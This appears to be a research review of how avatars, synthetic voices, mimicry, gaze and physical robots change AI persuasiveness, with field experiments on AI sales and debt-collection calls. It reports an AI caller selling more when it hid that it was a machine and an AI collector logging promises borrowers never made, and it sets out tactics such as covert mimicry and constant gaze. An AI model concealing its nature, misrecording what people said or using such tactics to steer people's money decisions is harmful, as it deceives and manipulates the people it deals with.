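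A more present face could also make people more guarded. *The Adaptation Paradox* cites work by Kiesler and colleagues in which an agent with more social presence brought back social pressure and made people disclose less of their sensitive information. The saver might tell a text chatbot about a gambling debt but hesitate to tell one with a face that seems to be watching.

### Cartoon faces and realistic ones

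In *I don't like my avatar* (2025), 22 people judged cartoon and realistic avatars of themselves, of the person they were talking to and of a stranger. They found the realistic versions eerier and less appealing, but felt more social presence with them. That presence might make realistic avatars more persuasive, but their eeriness could cancel the advantage. These avatars represented people, and an AI with the same face might get a different reaction.

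Participants found the avatars of themselves the creepiest. However, Bailenson's *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* describes studies in which students saw a photograph of an unfamiliar political candidate, sometimes blended with their own face. Students were more likely to vote for the candidate who looked a little like them. As with Hyun's similar-sounding voices, partial similarity may help where an obvious copy would put people off.

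In 2018 and 2019, Ilaria Torre's team tested whether people take advice from realistic faces, using a crash-landing task like the one they later ran at the Dublin museum. McDonnell and Mutlu (2021), in *Appearance*, report that people preferred a cartoon-like agent to a photorealistic one and were more inclined to accept its suggestions about what they needed to survive. But people also rated the photorealistic agent as unattractive, and earlier research links attractiveness to persuasion. A fair test of realism would need cartoon and photorealistic agents that people found equally attractive.

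Realistic faces can influence decisions. McDonnell and Mutlu describe an experiment by Dai and MacDorman in which a digital double of a real doctor influenced people's decisions in the same way as the doctor did. When Pan and Steed compared avatars with humanoid robots and real people, however, participants were less likely to choose the avatar's advice, whether or not the avatar was the expert.

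In *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, Tao, Liu and colleagues combined 13 studies with 2,343 participants. People rated highly realistic avatars the most trustworthy and moderately realistic ones the eeriest, roughly as the uncanny valley predicts. This pattern could explain some of the disagreement between single experiments, because a face that one team calls photorealistic might be only moderately realistic compared with another team's. The analysis measured trust through ratings, so it doesn't show which avatars' advice people would follow.

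### When the face and the voice don't match

McDonnell and Mutlu argue that people form expectations of an agent from its appearance. They expect more of how a photorealistic banker will sound and behave than of a cartoon whale, and a flat voice, a late smile or a fixed stare will violate those expectations. This would explain why improving an avatar's face can make it less trustworthy if the rest of it has not improved as much.

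Knowing the effect of a synthetic voice on its own helps show whether a mismatch matters. In *The Persuasiveness of Synthetic Speech versus Human Speech* (1999), Stern, Mullennix and colleagues measured the attitudes of 193 people, then played each of them a persuasive appeal in a human voice, a synthetic voice that was good for its time, or a poor synthetic voice. People liked the human voice and its speaker more, but the appeal was no more persuasive in that voice. With about 64 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or perhaps a quarter if people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones.

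*Persuasion and social perception of human vs. synthetic voice* (Stern, Mullennix and Yaroslavsky, 2006) also varied whether the message came from a person or a computer. Again, people preferred the human voice but were not more persuaded by it. Yee and colleagues found the same gap between ratings and influence for faces. Today's synthetic voices sound much more human than those of 1999, so any persuasive disadvantage is probably even smaller now.

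A synthetic voice may reduce trust more when it comes from a human-looking face. Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022) gave a virtual human one of three voices: a standard synthetic voice, a more natural neural one or a recording of a person. Both men and women trusted it less with the neural voice than with the human one. Men, but not women, also trusted it less with the standard synthetic voice, which sounded the least human of the three.

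If any mismatch between face and voice reduces trust, the standard voice should have done at least as badly as the neural one with both men and women. The women's ratings fit the uncanny valley better, since they distrusted the voice that came close to sounding human. But 79 people split across three voices and two genders leaves about 13 in each group, too few to conclude much from a difference between men and women. There was also no group that heard the voices without the face, so people may have distrusted the neural voice regardless of the face.

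Movement can clash with appearance too. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues varied how human an agent looked and how realistically it behaved. People's sense of being with someone was weakest when the agent's looks and behavior differed most in realism, as with a lifelike figure that hardly moves. A company that improves only its avatar's appearance could therefore weaken that sense.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that fully synthetic video still made a message less credible. People gave the message an average credibility rating of 6.18 in the baseline video and 5.64 when both the picture and the narration were synthetic, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Since the picture and the voice changed together, either one or a poor fit between them could explain the result. People also only watched the video, and a live avatar that answers questions might recover some of the lost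 credibility.

### Eye contact

A virtual speaker can appear to look at every listener at once, because the computer draws the scene separately for each person. Bailenson describes three projects in which a presenter in virtual reality read a passage to two listeners. In one condition, each listener saw the presenter looking straight at them the whole time. In the other, the presenter's gaze was normal.

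The presenter was a person using an avatar, and software kept the avatar's gaze constantly on the listeners. They never noticed that the gaze was artificial. They looked back at the presenter more and were more persuaded, women more than men. Software could control an AI's eyes in the same way.

Constant eye contact with every listener would be most useful to an AI that addresses a group, such as a virtual teacher or a salesperson talking to a couple. In a one-to-one conversation, an avatar can already look at its only listener the whole time, so there is no divided attention to improve on. Constant eye contact might even become uncomfortable in a long conversation, whereas these presenters only read a passage aloud.

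### Copying the listener's movements

People tend to like somewho subtly copies their posture or gestures, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether a computer could exploit this effect. Sixty-nine students put on virtual-reality helmets and saw the head and shoulders of a digital agent, which they knew was not a person. The agent spoke for 195 seconds in favor of a campus security policy (Jarrett, 2005, *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*).

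The agent copied the head movements of half the students after a four-second delay, which made the copying hard to notice. As a control, it replayed the previous participant's head movements to the other half, so both groups saw natural human movement and only its connection to the listener differed. Students whose own movements were copied found the agent more persuasive and more likeable, and they looked at it more.

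Eight students, roughly a quarter of those the agent copied, noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis. If these students were more attentive or suspicious than the rest, leaving them out would make the copying look more effective than it was, because the control group kept its equally suspicious students. A company that used copying also couldn't exclude the customers who noticed it.

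*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) reports two further experiments in which participants and life-sized avatars took turns describing photographs. Some of the avatars copied the participants' head and upper-body movements.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Delay | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailenson and Yee | 61 | 4 seconds | More persuasive, more likeable, looked at more |
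| Hale and Hamilton, first | 50 | 1 or 3 seconds | More rapport, but no significant change in trust |
| Hale and Hamilton, second | 40 | 3 seconds | No significant change in liking, rapport, trust or following advice |

In their first experiment, Hale and Hamilton found weak evidence that people felt more rapport with an avatar that copied them. For the second, they registered the analysis in advance and added a virtual maze in which people could follow an avatar's advice. Under their statistical model, the rapport ratings in the second experiment were nearly four times as likely if copying had no effect as if it had one. They consider the second experiment more reliable and suspect that the first result was a false positive.

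This doesn't directly refute the 2005 result, because their avatars described photographs rather than arguing for a policy. Other studies have had inconsistent results. In *Trusting digital chameleons*, Verberne, Ham and colleagues had people play an investment game and use a route planner with a virtual agent. According to Hale and Hamilton's summary, copying increased liking and trust with one avatar but not with another. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent*, which tested people with and without schizophrenia, found that mimicry improved answers to only one of three questions about comfort and did not make people more willing to meet the agent again.

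The direction of the copied movement may explain part of the inconsistency. When you tilt your head to your left, an avatar facing you can tilt to its right, as your reflection would, or to its own left. In *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, a virtual man called VIRTUO asked people questions about ordinary groceries, such as what ketchup tastes like, while copying their head movements in one of these two ways or not at all. An abstract of the work, *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*, reports that people felt more positive about him when he moved like a reflection and less positive when he copied them the other way. But Hale and Hamilton's avatars moved like reflections, so direction can't explain why copying had so little effect in their experiments.

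The kind of copying that people like may also be the easiest to notice. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) found that people noticed reflected head movements more often than other kinds of copying. Timing also matters. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying at a one-second delay, but only 1 of 26 noticed it at three seconds.

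Copying can still make a machine seem human when people have little else to go on. In another experiment from the 2008 paper, people had to say which of their partners was human, judging only by a single simple kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance, more often taking the computer for the person. But seeming human doesn't necessarily give a machine influence. *Mechanical Chameleons*, a pilot study, gave a social robot the same four-second copying routine during a survival task and found no significant effect on people's decisions.

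## Experiments with robots in the room

Unlike a face on a screen, a robot can move closer to someone, point at an object on their desk or touch their arm. An experimenter can test whether being in the room gives a robot more influence by comparing it with live video of the same robot, so that its appearance, voice and words stay the same.

In 2011, Bainbridge and colleagues compared how people responded to a humanoid robot in the room and on video. Their experiment is one of the 65 covered by Deng, Mutlu and Matarić's *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019). The robot asked people to move books, and one of its requests was to throw books in the trash. People greeted the robot and carried out its ordinary requests in both cases, but they were more likely to throw the books away when it was in the room. They also gave it more personal space there.

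The difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures clear. Misreading where the robot was pointing in a flat picture therefore probably doesn't explain it. Physical presence seems to have mattered only when people had a reason to hesitate, though it's less clear why. They may have trusted the robot's judgment more, or found it awkward to refuse a robot standing in front of them.

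### Whether the robot has to be there

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room, robots on video and animated characters. Robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on video. People responded in the same way to robots on video and animated characters. Li concludes that the advantage depends on sharing a room with the robot, and that just knowing it has a body is not enough.

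Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, had come close to the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, people reacted differently to a robot and an animated character, but in much the same way to a robot in the room and one somewhere else. That would suggest that people care more about whether the thing is real than whether it is nearby.

An experiment by Kiesler and colleagues gives some support to both views. McDonnell and Mutlu call it the most comprehensive comparison in Deng and colleagues' review. It compared four versions of the same agent: a robot in the room, a life-size video projection of the robot, a life-size projection of an animated version, and the animated version on a computer screen. People generally responded most favorably to the robot in the room and least favorably to the animation on the computer screen, with the two projections in between.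 Presence seemed to help, but so did being a real robot, even on video. The two animated versions also differed in size, which could explain part of the difference in how people responded to them.

Kiesler's team also measured whether people acted on an agent's health advice. Those who had spoken with the robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than those who had seen the robot on video or the animated character. This is closer to the savings example than throwing books away is, because the robot's advice was for the person's own benefit. But choosing a snack is a minor decision, and people who would do it to please a robot might not move £4,000.

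These comparisons all involve a screen that shows some kind of body, but a company choosing between a robot and a voice assistant needs to know how a robot compares with a voice alone. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* included that comparison. A hundred people solved puzzles. Three groups received personalized advice from a robot tutor, one by voice alone, one on video and one in person. A fourth group received random advice and a fifth received none. People learned more with the robot in the room. Each group had only about 20 people, and learning to solve a puzzle is different from changing one's mind. Still, people can benefit from a tutor's advice only if they take it, so the result is relevant to influence.

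*Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) cites an experiment by Mann and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow healthcare instructions from a robot than from a tablet, apparently because they were keener to interact with the robot. If they were keener because the robot was new to them, its advantage might shrink as they got used to it.

A robot's body can also make its message harder to remember. Powers and colleagues found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than of one with a virtual robot, and suggested that the real robot's novelty had distracted them. That would be a serious problem for a robot that relied on facts to persuade. But a robot can also direct people's attention with its hands. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and Mutlu in which people remembered more of what a robot told them when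 it pointed at things more often. An increase of one standard deviation in pointing predicted an increase in recall of 0.62 standard deviations for men but only 0.12 for women. A gap that large between men and women may be mostly noise, but it is plausible that pointing helps people remember whatever the robot can point at, such as a row in a table of interest rates.

### What 65 experiments add up to

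Deng and colleagues reviewed experiments published between 2003 and 2017 that compared a robot with a less physical version of the same agent. They counted how often the robot did better.

| Outcome | Robot better | No clear difference | Robot worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people perceived the agent | 43 | 7 | 7 |
| How people performed the task | 37 | 12 | 3 |

(The review gives the number of experiments with a measure of task performance as 57, but its counts and percentages fit 52.)

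The researchers see this count as strong support for physical robots. But it can't show how much a robot adds, because it gives a tiny effect as much weight as a huge one and an experiment with 20 people as much weight as one with 200. It is also weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because "task performance" includes the number of moves in a puzzle, reaction times and scores in a negotiation game as well as compliance.

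The proportion of positive results is also suspiciously high for experiments of this size. Of the 65 experiments, 24 had fewer than 30 participants, another 24 had between 30 and 60, and only 17 had more. If a robot's true advantage were half a standard deviation, which would be large compared with most effects of voices and faces, an experiment with 30 people in two equal groups would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time, and one with 60 people about half the time. Yet more than 70 per cent of the experiments favored the robot on each type of outcome.

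Some experiments were more sensitive than this calculation assumes, because each person met both versions of the agent. Some of the true effects may also be larger than half a standard deviation. But many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave them several chances to find a difference, and journals may have rejected other experiments that found none. Deng and colleagues suggest that the null results on perception may reflect highly variable ratings rather than a lack of benefit. They may be right, but variable ratings can also produce positive results by chance.

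Null results were more common for task performance (23 per cent) than for perceptions (12 per cent). Deng and colleagues suspect that a robot changes what people think of it more than it changes what they do. But in an experiment by Segura and colleagues, people chose to deal with a robot more often than with its virtual version and found it less annoying, even though their ratings of the two did not reflect this preference.

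In their review, Deng and colleagues also think a disembodied agent is good enough for tasks that mainly involve passing on information, as at an information kiosk, and for tasks in which people have to reveal personal information. They recommend robots for roles that involve a relationship with the user, such as a home companion. On this view, a bank would gain little from using a robot to tell customers its interest rates, but a company that wanted customers to keep coming back for a chat might gain more.

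### Obeying a robot in charge

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues used a tedious task instead of shocks. People sat at a computer and changed file extensions from ".jpg" to ".png" for up to 80 minutes. One of the researchers wrote in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that when someone tried to quit, an experimenter at another desk responded with a series of prods, which began with "Please continue. We need more data" and became more demanding. The session ended if the person still refused after the last prod. If they gave in and later tried to quit again, the prods started over.

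For half of the participants, the experimenter was "Jim", a 27-year-old man in a lab coat. For the others, Jim was a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice. The human kept 86 per cent of people working and the robot 46 per cent, Vice's *a robot made me do it* reports. People also protested more to the robot. Some obeyed it reluctantly, after arguing with it or trying to avoid the task, according to the paper as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

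The percentages match 6 people out of 13 with the robot and 12 out of 14 with the human. If the groups were that small, the true rate of obedience to the robot could be from about 20 to 75 per cent. The human was probably more effective, but how much more is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether people were obeying the robot or the researchers. They had volunteered for a university study, and the robot was asking them to finish it. Some may have kept going because they didn't want to spoil the researchers' data. An on-screen message reading "Please continue" might have kept nearly as many people working, but the experiment had no group that got text instead of a robot.

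*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the experiment to robots with different bodies, including one that participants were told a person was controlling remotely. About half of the participants continued under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect from the robot's body or how autonomous it seemed. They suggest that obedience depends more on how much authority people think the robot has.

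That explanation fits the result, because a small robot with a squeaky voice does not look commanding. It would also mean that a voice assistant in the same role might be just as hard to refuse. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed an effect, and the correlation between perceived authority and obedience could run the other way. People may see a robot as having authority because they have just spent an hour renaming files for it.

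Experiments that assigned authority to the robot have had mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) summarizes several of them. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues teamed people with a human and a robot, and found that whichever of the two had authority had more influence.

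In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to get people to change their answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority figure, and when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. The researchers suggest that people may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy, as reactance theory would predict. Similarly, McClurg reports that Jois and Wagner found people less likely to comply when a robot administered punishments.

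These results may be compatible. In the file-renaming experiment, people had no opinion about the files and only had to decide whether to carry on. In the memory tests, they had their own answer, and a robot that asserted its authority told them they were wrong. A robot adviser in a bank is more like the robot in the memory tests, because the saver already has a view about where the money should go. Presenting the robot as a senior official could therefore do more harm than good.

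### Following a robot in an emergency

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested people's trust in a robot during a fake fire. Volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

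All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. A few minutes earlier, it had led half of them into the wrong room and gone around in circles. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, had expected those people to ignore it, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

Only 13 people were in the group that saw the robot fail, so the true refusal rate could be as high as about a quarter. Even then, most people would follow a robot they had reason to doubt. It's less clear that they were wrong to follow it. The robot pointed to a real exit, and a person who sees a robot labeled for emergencies light up when the alarm sounds may reasonably assume that it has information about where the fire is. Its getting lost on the way to a conference room is only weak evidence against that assumption.

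Following the robot was harder to defend as good judgment in the follow-up tests. In one, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot directed them to a dark room whose entrance was blocked by furniture. Some people still followed its directions, and most did not leave safely by the way they had come in. The institute counts 42 volunteers in total, which leaves only 16 for these tests, so the exact proportions mean very little.

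People seem to trust robots less when the emergency is on a screen. In an earlier computer simulation, Robinette and Howard had 15 volunteers complete six scenarios in which a robot pointed to an exit. Everyone followed the robot in at least two scenarios, but only a third followed it in all six. The institute also says that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

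The robot's body may not explain the difference, because the real building also had smoke, a loud alarm and time pressure. The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under those conditions. An illuminated arrow or a calm voice from a loudspeaker might also have sent everyone to the back exit. Measuring the robot's contribution would require one group that got the same directions from a sign and another that got them from a loudspeaker, both with the same smoke.

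Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a simulated emergency in which a robot directed them one way while an animated crowd went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. A robot that ran on a language model could give such explanations to anyone who hesitated, whether or not its directions were sound.

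### A faulty robot at home

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment without the time pressure of an emergency. Forty people visited a home where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to do unusual things, including throwing away unopened letters and pouring orange juice on a plant.

People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made no substantial difference to whether they did what it asked. The type of request mattered more, particularly whether its consequences could be undone.

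Each group had about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop in compliance of 30 percentage points. The result is still consistent with the fake-fire experiment, and it suggests that questionnaires about trust may not show how people will behave. A company that asked customers how much they trusted its robot might conclude that they had learned to be careful with it, even though they still followed its instructions.

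Politeness towards the researchers could explain much of this. Participants know that someone has arranged the letters, the plant and the books, and they may assume that nothing of value is at stake when they pour juice on the plant or put the books in the trash. They might never pour juice on a plant of their own.

### Pressure from several robots

A group of robots can put pressure on people in a way that a single adviser can't. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length after everyone else had given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with small humanoid robots. Adults gave in to a group of humans but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine did give in to the robots, answering 87 per cent of the questions correctly when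 alone and 75 per cent when the robots were there. About three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

The children's result is worrying because they could see the right answer for themselves. It also suggests that experiments on students, who make up most of the samples in this field, may understate how much robots influence younger users, including those who own AI toys. But the children may have taken the robots to be part of a lesson run by adults, and so gone along with what the adults seemed to want.

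Adults do sometimes conform to robots. Franklin and Ashton cite an experiment by Salomons and colleagues in which people changed their first answers to match those of a group of robots. The results probably differ because of how obvious the answer was. People who can see which line is longer learn nothing from a robot's opinion, but on a harder question they might treat agreement among several robots as evidence. It would be poor evidence if the robots all ran the same software, just as the five synthetic voices that praised a book in Lee and Nass's experiment were not five independent reviewers.

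### Human-like robots and compliance

If physical presence helps because it makes a robot seem more like a person, a more human-like robot should be more influential. The evidence is weak. McClurg cites four studies, including Geiskkovitch and colleagues', that varied how human-like a robot was and found no significant effect on compliance. Agrawal and Williams found that people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they saw it as more human-like, but those people may have differed in other ways from the ones who saw only a machine.

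More social behavior can also provoke resistance. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance and compliance* (Ghazali et al., 2018) compared robots with different social cues. One had a human-like face, a voice and blinking eyes, and another also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with emotion. The more expressive robot caused more reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task. Expressive robots may therefore be least effective with customers who care a lot about the decision.

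*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, so the overall figure mainly reflects impressions. Analysed separately, task performance, empathy and how safe people felt showed no positive effect. The benefits depended heavily on context and were most consistent when the robot's job was social.

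This analysis compares more human-like robots with less human-like ones, so it doesn't directly test whether a robot is more persuasive than text. It does show that a better impression of a robot doesn't necessarily change what people do. Experiments on synthetic voices and on-screen faces have repeatedly found the same thing.

The words a robot uses may matter more than its looks. According to McClurg's summary, people complied more with negative feedback than positive feedback, with coercion than offers of reward, and with emotional appeals than logical ones. But Saunderson and Nejat found that rewards worked better than penalties, so none of these tactics is reliable. Tone also had inconsistent effects. Two studies found no difference between a playful robot and a factual one, while Goetz and colleagues found that people complied more when the robot's tone suited the seriousness of the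 task. An AI could use nearly all of these tactics in text.

The apparent gender of a robot's voice can affect compliance. In an experiment by Siegel and colleagues, men were more likely to comply with a robot that sounded female, and Franklin and Ashton report that the men were also more likely to give it money. The robot's apparent gender made no difference to women's compliance. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a much larger study, found no overall advantage for female or male voices, but its callers did not ask for donations.

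### From scripted robots to language models

Most of these robots could say very little beyond making a request, giving directions or repeating a prod. In some cases a person secretly controlled the robot, as a hidden researcher did in the fake fire. This lets experimenters study robots that nobody can build yet, but it also removes the misunderstandings and delays of a robot working on its own. Such delays tired some users of the robot in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*.

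A robot that could answer objections as a language model does might be much more persuasive than the scripted robots in these experiments, but its body wouldn't necessarily add more than theirs did. If an AI can make a good case in any medium, being in the room might matter less, because people would have better reasons than politeness to agree. But it might matter more if people listened to a robot for longer than to a screen and so heard more of its arguments.

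Novelty is another reason for caution. Most of the experiments that Deng and colleagues reviewed were short, and talking robots were unfamiliar to most people in the 2000s and 2010s. People first judge a robot largely by its appearance, but that impression matters less as they learn what the robot can and can't do. If Heyselaar is right that people treat machines as social actors only while the machines are new, robots could lose much of their influence as they become common.

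Some evidence suggests that the appeal lasts beyond a first meeting. Franklin and Ashton cite a home study by Kidd and Breazeal in which participants preferred a robot to a computer and kept interacting with it for longer. Longer use gives a robot more opportunities to influence someone, even if each piece of advice is no more persuasive than it would be in text. It could also lead to emotional reliance. Deng and colleagues warn that people may become attached to a robot and feel grief or anxiety when it is taken away, but they support this only by analogy, citing a 1975 study about young children's blankets.

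A direct test would be feasible. Suppose the same language model gives people the same savings advice through a robot, a loudspeaker or a screen. Detecting a difference of 5 points on a 100-point scale would take about 390 people per group, or 75 if a pre-test strongly predicts their final scores. With half-hour sessions, one robot could advise 390 people in about five working weeks, or 75 in one. The robot should give its advice without a researcher in the room, and participants should have some of their own money at stake, so that they are less likely to follow the advice out of politeness to the university.

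Franklin and Ashton raise a concern that even this experiment would miss. People often come to like what they find themselves doing, so a robot that gets someone to act differently may also change what that person wants. They argue that a robot that learns and adapts to its user's preferences could also shape them, perhaps by making the user more predictable. Their claim that any change in behavior creates new preferences goes too far, since many people who obeyed the robot in the file-renaming experiment did so grudgingly and presumably did not come to like it. The claim is more plausible for a companion robot that suggests the same walk, program or purchase every day for a year.

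## Field experiments with AI sales and debt-collection calls

Companies can randomly assign the customers they phone to a human or an AI caller, usually without telling them about the experiment, and see what the customers do with their own money. This is a tougher test than a laboratory study, where volunteers may follow a machine's advice just to be polite to the researchers and rarely lose anything by doing so.

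Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, tested sales calls with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A proficient salesperson, an inexperienced one or an AI following a tight script called each customer to offer a loan renewal. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of the call, after the conversation, after the purchase or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS.

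When the AI did not identify itself, it sold as often as the proficient salespeople and four times as often as the inexperienced ones. When it identified itself in one sentence at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. If the inexperienced salespeople sold to 5 customers in 100, the undisclosed AI would have sold to 20 and the disclosed AI to about 4, slightly fewer than the inexperienced salespeople.

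This effect comes from being taken for a human, not from voice, because customers in the AI groups all heard the same machine make the same offer and only some of them knew it was a machine. No group got the offer in text, so the disclosed AI might have sold more or less than a written message from the same company. The experiment does show that a scripted AI from before 2019 could pass for a person on a sales call, though a later paper notes that customers responded within about a minute.

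Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice, since the AI was just as competent either way. But the disclosure may also have been useful information. A company that sells by machine can make the same offer to thousands of people an hour, so a customer has less reason to think anyone chose the offer for them. Disclosure did less harm when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so disclosure might do less harm today.

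### Truck drivers and a bot that says "um"

Disclosure had a much smaller effect in a newer experiment. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a Chinese freight platform to calls from different versions of a voice bot that offered them loads. When the bot identified itself at the start, drivers were about 11 per cent less likely to respond.

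The two figures measure different decisions, and a driver who responds to a dispatcher commits to much less than a customer who takes out a loan. The drivers also wanted work, and the bot was offering it. The loan customers had more reason to ask what the caller stood to gain, and the Persuasion Knowledge Model predicts the most resistance in such cases. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation, but they show that 80 per cent is not a general estimate of the effect of disclosure.

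Xu and colleagues also added interjections and filler words, such as "um" and "well", to some versions of the bot. These raised the response rate by 5.6 per cent, the length of conversations by 24.9 per cent and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1 per cent. The benefit was similar whether or not the bot identified itself as a bot, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*. Human-like speech can therefore influence people who know they are talking to a machine, as the theory that computers are social actors predicts.

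The drivers also gave more information to the bot that said "um", which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of trust. This fits Iglesias and Packard's finding that a machine-like voice made people less willing to share personal details, if the quality of the voice caused that reluctance.

### Which voice sells best

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 AI sales calls. It found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a flirtatious one. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its apparent gender mattered only in combination with its tone. *The Sound of Persuasion* also found no overall difference by gender.

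The AI was also more successful when it made statements than when it asked questions, including rhetorical ones. A company could make the same change in a text message, so this result has little to do with voice.

The abstract gives no effect sizes, but the number of calls gives a rough idea of how small an effect the experiments could detect. If one experiment split 25,000 calls between three tones, and about 5 per cent of customers bought, it could reliably detect a difference of about one percentage point. A rise from 5 to 6 per cent would give the company a fifth more sales, although the tone of voice would have changed one decision in every hundred calls. An effect can be valuable to a seller and still be too small for most laboratory experiments to detect.

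The voices' effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. Even with this many calls, some of these patterns could be due to chance, because there are so many combinations to compare. A company that matched voices to types of customer would need to test each match on new calls.

Tone appeared to matter much more in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory experiment, where an authoritative voice made people far more likely to choose a product and an urgent voice lowered their trust. On real calls, a stern voice did not clearly outperform other tones, but it did not backfire either. Sternness differs somewhat from authority and urgency, but the field result is a good reason to doubt that a commanding voice is nearly as persuasive on real calls as it was in a simulated shop.

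### Collecting debts

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, tested whether AI could get people to do something they would rather avoid, unlike accepting a loan renewal, which can be attractive. They studied a Chinese online lender that used human and AI callers to press borrowers for overdue payments. The AI sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay or a claim to have paid already, and answered from a script. Its voice was easy to recognize as synthetic.

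One of the company's rules created a natural experiment. Among borrowers who had been late before, the AI handled nearly all those who still owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less, while humans took over the larger debts by the sixth day. People who owe 299 yuan are much like people who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff should be due to the caller. Borrowers just below the cutoff had repaid 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than those just above it after a month, and about 5 points less after a year. These figures discount later payments slightly to allow for interest. Human callers also phoned the borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

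The company also ran a randomized experiment on larger debts. Half the borrowers dealt only with human callers. The other half got AI callers for the first four days of calls and humans after that. On the first day, humans collected about 27 per cent of the overdue money and AI about 18 per cent. By the fourth day of calls, the totals were roughly 50 per cent for humans and 38 per cent for AI.

Human callers then narrowed this 12-point gap to 2 points by ten days after the due date and 0.8 points by thirty days. After a year, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 0.7 points less. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

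Choi and colleagues tested whether any poor start does lasting harm. Borrowers whose first calls came at a weekend, or from inexperienced staff, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. The researchers suggest that contact with AI is uniquely damaging, though they acknowledge that the test is not conclusive. On the first day, inexperienced staff collected only 1.1 points less than their senior colleagues, while AI collected 9 points less than humans, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done just as much lasting harm.

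### Promises to a machine

Both kinds of caller tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues compared the first call each borrower answered, on a day when callers almost never contacted the borrower's relatives or coworkers.

| First answered call | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 28 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Borrowers who promised to pay | 44% | about 65% |
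| Extra same-day repayment among those who promised | 13 points | 25 points |

The last row compares borrowers who made a promise with those who didn't, for each kind of caller. Borrowers made fewer promises to the AI and were less likely to keep them. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine creates less of an obligation. They cite Melo, Marsella and Gratch, who concluded that people don't feel guilty about exploiting machines.

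Borrowers decided for themselves whether to promise, so the table doesn't prove that promising caused anyone to pay. People who already meant to pay may have been more willing to say so to a human. The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers hadn't made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as containing a promise and found that 16 contained none. Correcting for such errors would raise the AI's figure in the last row from 13 to about 16 points, still well below 25.

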